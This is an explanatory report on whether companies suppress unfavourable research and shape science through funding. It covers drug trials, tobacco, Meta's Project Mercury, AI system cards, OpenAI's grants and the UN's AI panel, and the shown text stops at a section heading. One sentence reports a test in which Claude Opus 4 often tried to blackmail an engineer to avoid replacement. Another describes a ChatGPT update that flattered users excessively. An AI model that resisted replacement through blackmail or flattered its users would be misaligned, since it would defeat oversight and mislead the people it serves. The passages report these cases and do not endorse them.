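*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how common the practice was across a whole class of drugs, which a single scandal cannot show. A company that wants a drug approved must tell the FDA about each relevant trial in advance, including the main outcome it will measure, and must then report the result. The study therefore had a full list of the companies' trials, which studies of selective reporting usually lack.

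Researchers searched the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had included 12,564 adult patients. When they couldn't find a trial, they wrote to the drug's manufacturer.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
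| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to be successes. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be successes. Eleven of the published papers highlighted a favourable result that was not the trial's main outcome, and nine of those left out the main outcome.

The published papers also made the drugs look more effective. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an increase of about a third. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore added about 0.06, and the papers' flattering reporting of the other trials added about 0.04. A law that made the companies publish a paper on every trial but let them choose which outcomes to report could have left much of the reporting error in place.

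Turner and his co-authors could not tell whether a company had never submitted a negative trial or a journal had rejected it as dull. They measured how well the drugs worked, not their side effects, so the figures are only indirect evidence about safety studies. Psychiatric News noted that each drug still beat placebo when they counted all the trials. A later study of the same kind of drugs in anxiety disorders found a smaller distortion, with published papers exaggerating the benefit by 15%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal.

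### Meta

Meta resembles Fernhill more than a drug company does, because it makes software that people use every day and can study their mood without a regulator's permission.

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. Six months later Frances Haugen's leak revealed less favourable research. In one internal survey, about a third of teenage girls who had problems with body image said that Instagram made those problems worse. Meta replied that the survey covered twelve problems, and that on the other eleven, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It added that some of the leaked research involved only about forty teenagers. These points were reasonable, but the evidence was weak, because girls who say that Instagram harmed or helped them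 may be wrong about the cause.

Another study, which Meta called Project Mercury, used a better method. It became public in November 2025, when school districts suing Meta and other companies described it in a court filing, using documents that Meta had to hand over. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, the study began in 2019 and was meant to examine how Meta's apps affect polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social life.

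Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". According to Firstpost, another asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers that had hidden evidence of harm.

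Reuters reported in *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that the plaintiffs also allege Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. As the plaintiffs describe it, Project Mercury concerned people who gave up Facebook, not teenage girls in particular. Meta's answer could therefore have been literally true but still given Congress the wrong impression.

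Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, which showed little about Facebook's effect. The problem is real, since participants know they have quit and may report feeling better because they expect to. But every experiment of this kind has the same weakness, and Meta could have published the result with a warning.

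Independent researchers had already published a similar study. The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and found that their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. In 2020 a larger academic team, working with Meta, repeated the test with nearly 20,000 Facebook users over six weeks. They reported in 2025 that leaving Facebook had improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. If Project Mercury found an effect of that size, publishing it would have added only a little to scientific knowledge. Publication would have mattered more to parents and legislators, because Meta could no longer have treated the harm as something only its critics had found.

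The trials of 2026 have not settled whether Meta withheld the study. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after New Mexico won its own verdict, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Centre noted that the judge refused a new trial. Meta has appealed and disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

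The trial most likely to test what Meta knew began in August. A coalition of states had sued in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first on behalf of the rest, according to AFP's *Meta meets its own 'tobacco' moment in court* (2026). On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children, which settled the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) put the sum at "up to" $17 billion. The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement leaves the disputed facts undecided, though a company may pay that much because it expects to lose. The Los Angeles verdict concerned the design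 of the products, so it does not establish why Meta ended Project Mercury.

### Late and missing system cards

There is much less evidence about AI companies. It is easiest to check whether they publish system cards on time. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for significant new models. In 2025 several products came out without a safety report.

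| Product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google explained that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment. When the model's safety report appeared, Google said that the model had not reached any of the dangerous levels of capability that the company tracks. If that was the result all along, Google had held back a favourable result for three weeks, which looks more like haste than concealment. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises.

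Publishing a safety report late does some harm, because people use the model before they can read about its risks. But a delay is weak evidence of selective reporting unless companies publish bad results later than good ones, and four products are too few to show whether they do.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI itself released the best-known numbers about harm to users. On 27 October 2025 it estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Based on the 800 million weekly users the company had recently reported, this is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

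No law required OpenAI to publish these figures. It did so two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. It included them in an announcement that an update had made ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change.

The figures don't show whether ChatGPT makes people ill. In American surveys, about 5% of adults report that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many such people. Figures over time would be more useful, because a jump after a new model's release would be a reason to suspect the model. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, complained in the New York Times that the company had given no earlier months for comparison, and asked it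 to report regularly. OpenAI may have left out older figures, or it may have only just started counting.

AI companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings about their products. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in a system card that Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The Anthropic result attracted a great deal of attention, but nobody could have been hurt in the test. A company takes a greater legal risk when it publishes a study of harm to its actual customers, as OpenAI did.

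Sometimes a company has no unfavourable study to withhold because it did not test for the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off before the release, but that it had no specific test for flattery and had relied on other results that looked good.

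### What staff have said

Accounts from employees are the most direct evidence that AI companies have suppressed research, but they are hard to check. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. A current employee said that the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. If the account is accurate, this is the clearest example of an AI company blocking an unfavourable safety comparison. But the same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. This suggests that managers were probably worried about publicity in general. A person close to the company said that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the developer time to fix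 the problem.

Google had faced similar complaints before. In 2020 its managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's staff. She objected and left the company in a dispute over whether she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant work. Reuters reported that year that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three other papers. The public lost little in Gebru's case, because she and her co-authors published the paper the following year. But the paper reviewed existing research, so outsiders could have written it. Google could have stopped a study based on its private data much more easily.

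Complaints about OpenAI mostly concern its caution about publishing and the emphasis of its research. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because he found it hard to publish on subjects that mattered to him. He said some limits on publication were reasonable and that he had helped to write OpenAI's. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was drifting from research towards advocacy. OpenAI said the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Neither man identified a finished study that OpenAI had hidden because it showed that a product was dangerous.

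Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who knew of a withheld study would have had a strong financial reason not to mention it. OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them.

METR found that Anthropic described the acceleration of its research less frankly in public than in private. This is better evidence in one respect, because METR had read both versions of the risk report. But the difference in frankness was modest, and Anthropic itself had given METR access.

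### How strong the AI evidence is

The case against the tobacco companies is by far the strongest. A judge who had seen their internal documents and heard their defence found that they had suppressed research, and a higher court agreed. For antidepressants, the evidence that the published record was distorted is nearly as good, but the evidence about who distorted it is weaker. The case against Meta rests on its own documents, as quoted by people who are suing it, and Meta disputes what the documents mean. The evidence against AI companies consists of delays, a few staff accounts and some selective wording. No court has found that an AI company concealed a safety study, and no document comparable to those on Meta's Project Mercury has yet shown an AI company halting a study that had found harm to users.

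An industry that withheld no unfavourable studies would leave a record like this, but so would one whose withholding had not yet been exposed. In 1964, ten years after the Frank Statement, the public had seen almost none of the documents that Kessler later relied on. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide may force AI companies to hand over their research, as the school districts' case did with Meta. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Neither the lawsuits nor the FTC's orders give outsiders a complete list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results, which Turner and his co-authors had. Without such a list, nobody can calculate what share of AI companies' unfavourable studies reaches the public.

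The older cases also differ from AI in ways that make the comparison misleading. Independent scientists could study smokers without Philip Morris's help, and they established that cigarettes kill while the companies were still denying it. They would struggle to do the same for chatbots because the companies hold the chats, so concealment could do more damage than it did with tobacco. The harm from smoking was enormous, though, and by the mid-1960s it was beyond serious doubt, whereas a manager at Fernhill who thinks a study of teenagers' mood is too weak to publish may be right.

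The FDA and the manufacturer agreed in advance what would count as success in a drug trial, so Turner could identify the papers that had departed from the plan. AI companies have no agreed pass mark for a test of flattery or emotional dependence. If Fernhill's chatbot left teenagers lonelier but less anxious, two honest researchers could disagree about whether the study was unfavourable.

Delay also matters more for AI than for drugs. Doctors were still prescribing paroxetine when the new analysis of Study 329 appeared in 2015, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If Fernhill withheld a bad result for a year and then published it in full, parents would be reading about a chatbot that their children no longer used.

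## Does company money change what researchers study and find?

A company that published all its own studies could still shape the evidence by choosing which outsiders to support. Fernhill gives free computing and private chats to one psychiatrist's laboratory and no other. The support may change what she concludes or decides to study, or it may change nothing. Researchers have looked for such effects mainly by comparing what scientists with and without company money say about the same question. They have done this longest for tobacco and drugs.

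### Secondhand smoke and drug trials

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of research on secondhand smoke, published between 1980 and 1995. These reviews are useful for studying the influence of company money because their authors had much the same studies to summarise. Two assessors rated the quality of each review, and Barnes and Bero checked whether any of its authors had received tobacco industry money or taken part in activities the industry sponsored.

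| Authors of the review | Concluded that secondhand smoke is harmful | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 2 | 29 |
| Without known tobacco ties | 65 | 10 |

Among reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 94% concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero calculated that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high when authors had tobacco ties. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 16 to 477, mainly because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion. Few readers could have noticed the pattern, because only 23% of the reviews disclosed who had paid for them.

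Tobacco companies' money may not have changed many scientists' views, because the companies looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. But a reader who knew about a scientist's tie to the companies could have guessed that scientist's conclusion almost every time.

Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, was written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence was weakest on harm, which is what safety studies measure. The ratio for favourable findings on side effects was 1.37, but it came from so few studies that the true figure could plausibly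 be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

Lundh and his co-authors found that poor research methods did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of those who dropped out. The company-funded studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. However, the conclusions of these studies agreed with their results less often.

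Part of the gap may arise without any bias, because drug companies abandon many weak drugs early, so those that reach a large trial may be more likely to work than the treatments academics choose to test. But this can't explain the results of trials that compared one newer antipsychotic drug with another. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that in about 90% of such trials paid for by a drug company, the overall outcome favoured that company's drug. The title of their paper, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes a circle of results that cannot all reflect which drug is best. A company can help its drug win by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or by measuring the outcome on which its own drug does well, and a trial designed this way can still pass the standard checks.

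### Influence without fraud

A company can also influence a field without changing how any study is designed. Suppose ten laboratories study Fernhill's chatbot. Five measure teenagers' mood right after a chat and find that it rises by 0.10 standard deviations. The other five follow teenagers for a year and find that heavy use lowers their mood by 0.20 standard deviations. All ten are right about what they measured. If each publishes one paper, the average effect is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations.

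Fernhill now gives money to the first five laboratories, which publish twice as many papers. The new average is

(10 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.20) ÷ 15 = 0.

A reader who averaged the papers' results would now conclude that the chatbot had no effect on mood. Fernhill has not asked anyone to change a method or hide a result, and it may sincerely believe that it has funded the most productive scientists. A careful reader would distinguish between the two kinds of study, but journalists and politicians often don't.

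The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a mathematical model of this process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their main example is a group of heart drugs. In the 1980s many researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed a reasonable predictor of whether they would prevent sudden death. Drug companies supported researchers who used this measure, and the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats. A government-funded trial then counted deaths. Among patients taking either of two popular drugs, 63 out of 755 died, compared with 26 out of 743 on a placebo.

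Funders can also steer researchers towards subjects that are safer for the funder. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that most of the money from the tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Some of it went to projects that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets. Even the ordinary science that the council funded helped the companies, because their lawyers could show a jury the list of universities and medical schools the council had supported, as they did at a Mississippi trial in 1990.

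### Social media research

Social media companies decide who sees their data, as AI companies do. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured how many leading papers on social media came from researchers with ties to the companies. They examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they searched public records for funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, employment there, or past work with the companies' staff. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a tie within the three to five years that the journal's rules cover. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

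| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any tie | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a disclosable tie anyway | 42% |
| Papers whose academic editor had a disclosable tie | 35% |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% |

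About half of the papers had an industry tie, but only a fifth of all the papers disclosed one. Authors failed to disclose funding, employment and collaboration at similar rates, which suggests they were not merely confused about one type. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie to a company, but papers have several authors and the people with ties published more. When the researchers added up the years for which each company had funded or worked with each author, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Scientists with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so an editor would have had trouble finding an experienced reviewer with no links to the companies.

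Of the 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34% also had at least one tie, and the published papers disclosed none of these ties. Journals don't usually print editors' interests beside a paper, so some editors may have declared theirs privately. Editors with ties also handled papers by their own current or recent co-authors, which is harder to excuse. Such papers made up 11% of those they handled, and the study found no case of an editor without ties doing this.

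Bak-Coleman and his co-authors estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. This figure is much less certain than the 49%. Most reviewers are anonymous, so the estimate assumes that they resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. It also includes papers by independent authors if a reviewer had recently worked with someone at Google, a tie that some readers would not consider important.

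However, the 49% may be too low. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Their method also misses shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts. Some of the missing ties would belong to people already on the list, so the true percentage of papers may not be much higher.

Papers with ties to companies were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests whether users will pass on false headlines. They were rare in research on how platforms work, which seems more likely to find fault with a company's product. This pattern fits the worry that companies steer attention towards their users' choices. But papers on mental health, the subject closest to Fernhill's studies, had ties about as often as the sample as a whole.

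Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention, measured by academic citations, news stories, policy documents and other mentions. Companies' publicity might explain that, but so might better data or more famous authors.

The study cannot show that money caused any of these patterns. Fame may attract companies to a scientist, or company data may help make the scientist famous. Companies may change what researchers study, or choose researchers who already study what the companies want studied. Unlike Barnes and Bero, the researchers didn't compare the conclusions of papers with and without ties on the same question. Their results are good evidence that authors often fail to disclose ties, but they don't show how much less to trust a paper with ties.

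Cailin O'Connor, one of the study's authors, later wrote the philosophers' open letter with Craig Callender. She had therefore taken a public position on disclosure by the summer, which is a reason to look closely at the study's methods. The researchers describe their methods in detail but have not released the data, because it would identify individual scientists. Outsiders would have to repeat the search to check the results. The researchers declare their own links to AI companies at length, including accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences and Microsoft's support for a research centre that two of them belong to.

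### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first circulated in 2020, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs, internships and student funding, the number rose to 32 of the 33.

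These figures are easy to misread. The ethics group had 49 professors, and the funding of 16 was unknown, so the known recipients of direct funding made up 39% of the group. A student internship many years earlier was enough to put someone among the 32. Professors who worked on any aspect of AI were just as likely to have received direct funding as those who wrote about its ethics, which suggests that the companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists.

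Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who need grants may adjust their questions without being asked, and that years of friendly contact can make a company's way of thinking seem natural. They do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. They also point out that when a campaign group criticised Google, the company itself treated funding as a reason to question the group's work, because the money came from Oracle, a rival.

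*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), a newer study covering many more papers, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It used the acknowledgements, where authors thank their funders, to identify papers that technology companies had paid for. Their share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The fall does not necessarily mean that companies were paying for less research, because some may have published their work on their own websites instead.

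Gnewuch and Ruas found that between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. They also found that company-funded papers tended to cite one another, though the difference was only about 2%. Both results could arise because companies pay for work on the most popular problems, where the newest papers matter most.

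The 11% and the earlier study's 52% measure different things. Gnewuch and Ruas counted companies that paid for a particular paper, while Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors who had taken a company's money at any time. Counting acknowledgements also leaves out work by a company's own staff. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2023.

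Neither study of AI compared researchers' conclusions. Repeating Barnes and Bero's test would require dozens of papers on one question, such as whether a year of heavy chatbot use makes teenagers sadder. Few exist so far, so the evidence that company money changes findings about AI comes mostly from other industries and from individual cases.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a test of original mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

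Few people noticed OpenAI's involvement until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems did not know about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have special access to the test. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

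Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back as a check. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

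Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to develop o3 and had downloaded the problems only long after finalizing the training data. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was genuine, though Epoch had not yet verified it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because it used more computing power or a different set of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's later models scored above 25%.

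Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI's money made the test easier or the score false. But people judged the score in December without knowing that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to help if they had known. Epoch could not have told them in time without breaking the secrecy clause in its contract.

### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

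OpenAI now pays for research on the question that Fernhill's unpublished studies address. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), posted on 8 September, offered $5 million for studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for a single project. The topics include emotional wellbeing, friendships and the design of safeguards.

The terms give researchers some protection. OpenAI says it will judge proposals partly on whether readers could trust the results, including results that AI companies would not welcome. Applicants must declare their financial relationships and other conflicts of interest. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish, and it does not mention any right to approve or delay a paper in its announcement.

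OpenAI still chooses the researchers. A panel of its own experts and advisers reviews the applications and considers, among other things, how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research. The panel may give preference to work involving ChatGPT. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report with their results, but the grant does not require them to publish. If a researcher found that ChatGPT harmed teenagers and never published the result, OpenAI would know about it and the public might not.

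SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that encouraging publication is weaker than guaranteeing the right to publish. Grantees will also have to sign further terms that the announcement does not describe. The post adds that OpenAI does not require pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their planned methods and main outcome before starting. Without it, readers would struggle to tell whether a grantee had later switched to a more flattering outcome. These criticisms are fair, and OpenAI could easily address them by changing the grant agreement.

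Applicants propose their own completion dates, so a researcher could follow teenagers for two years if the budget allowed. SmarterArticles is less persuasive when it argues that grantees have no time for a long study because they learn of their awards in November and must send an update early in 2027. That update is mainly a progress report, with early findings included only "where appropriate".

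A company with many applicants for its grants could fund researchers whose views already suit it, without persuading anyone to soften theirs. For *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI set aside up to $2 million and received more than 1,000 applications, which its own team reviewed. If every grant had been $100,000, only about one applicant in fifty could have succeeded. OpenAI may have chosen entirely on merit, but outsiders could check only by comparing the winners with the rejected applicants.

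OpenAI's *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant*, a smaller scheme worth €500,000, shows how a call for proposals can favour one kind of question. The work it offers to support includes research on "new ways AI can enrich youth development and education", child safety and tests of safeguards. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could find something to apply for, but none of the listed topics directly addresses whether teenagers would be better off without chatbots.

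### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and reports every year on AI's opportunities and risks. When governments negotiated its creation, they disagreed about how independent of them it should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts, and richer countries opposed this. Governments disagreed much less about the need to protect the panel from large technology companies.

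In September 2026, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on this panel, which had assessed OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgment followed Ahmed's investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times into the panel's ties to donors behind the two companies.

The UN had described its safeguards before then. Its *FAQ* says that panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It also says that UN staff do not direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) says that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary.

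The public cannot see those declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained about this in July, two months before Ahmed's investigation, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, but gave no amounts or conditions and did not publish any member's interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted it to work more like the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, a committee reviews declarations in confidence.

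Neither the acknowledgement of conflicts nor the missing declarations show that the panel softened a finding. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel's report for concentrating on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk, subjects that do little to flatter OpenAI or Anthropic. But a donor who feared such risks might welcome that emphasis, and a critic who thought AI's present harms more important would want to know who the donor was. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote their article, discloses that she served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

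### Money that passes through a foundation

The donors in Ahmed's report are indirectly connected to the companies. If Fernhill pays a psychiatrist, it chooses her and can stop paying her. If a foundation that owns Fernhill shares pays her, Fernhill may have no say, but the foundation still has a reason to want the company to prosper.

The strength of that reason depends on how much the foundation has invested. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 60% of it in Fernhill shares. A study that cut Fernhill's share price by 10% would cost the foundation $600 million. If only 0.5% of its money were in Fernhill, the same study would cost it $5 million, which its trustees might not notice. Many foundations and universities hold a few shares in large technology companies through ordinary investment funds, so a list that treated both cases alike would make almost everyone look compromised.

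Who runs the foundation also matters. The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI's business after a restructuring in October 2025, and it appoints the company's directors, so a grant from it would be close to a grant from the company. OpenAI says the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC, pays for the research on teenagers, not the Foundation, so those grants are direct payments. If the Foundation ran the same programme, a rule that covered only payments by AI companies could miss it, even though little would have changed for the researchers.

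Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a more distant case. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also given a great deal of money to groups that warn about advanced AI. He was an early backer of LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's two chairs. Tallinn's shares give him a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but some of the groups he funds have called for a pause in developing more powerful models. Readers would need to know about both to guess which way his money might sway a researcher.

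Public programmes can combine money from government, industry and philanthropy. Kahl describes one, the British government's Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million from all three by February 2026. It awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project led by Bengio, who sits on the programme's advisory board. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. A researcher with such a grant may have received some company money, but no company would have chosen the project.

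A foundation's name can also suggest a tie that hardly exists. The Volkswagen Foundation supported Gnewuch and Ruas's count of AI papers. Part of the foundation's income comes from dividends on Volkswagen shares owned by the German state of Lower Saxony, but it is independent of the car maker, which had little to gain from the study.

### What researchers gain from the companies

Researchers often accept ties to companies because they can't do the work without them. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are strong critics of industry funding, concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They want the law to force companies to grant that access.

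In its announcement of grants for research on teenagers, OpenAI offers money but no private data from ChatGPT, and applicants have to explain how they will recruit their own participants. The company's work with economists comes closer to providing what outsiders can't get elsewhere, since a university could survey workers about AI but couldn't observe what millions of them ask AI to do. In June OpenAI (2026) announced an Economic Research Exchange to expand its "carefully scoped collaborations" with outside researchers. Its own economists already combine research on jobs and companies with analysis of how people use its products, using methods meant to protect users' privacy.

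Such partnerships can produce results that are unwelcome to the company. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found more loneliness among heavy users. It was part of a larger project in which software also analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without researchers reading them, which no independent team could have done. A rule that treated every company tie as a sign of bias would have led readers to distrust this study, even though OpenAI had little reason to want its findings.

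In a more ambitious project during the American election of 2020, Meta let academics replace some Facebook users' usual feed, which an algorithm arranges, with one that showed the newest posts first. Only the company could have made this change. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that three months of the simpler feed had no detectable effect on users' political polarisation. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers' contents. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, judged the research rigorous but did not think the arrangement should be a model for others. He called it "independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what was possible.

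In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. Guess and his co-authors had therefore compared the simpler feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. They agreed that a different algorithm might have given different results. Meta still controlled the product being studied, even though the academics had designed the experiment and controlled the text of the paper.

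## What do registers of payments to doctors show, and do they cover AI?

If Fernhill made antidepressants instead of a chatbot, anyone could look up what it paid its two psychiatrists. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires drug and device companies to report such payments to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. CMS publishes the reports in a register called Open Payments. Companies have been filing since 2013, so the register is the best evidence of what a similar rule for AI companies might achieve.

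### How a payment reaches the register

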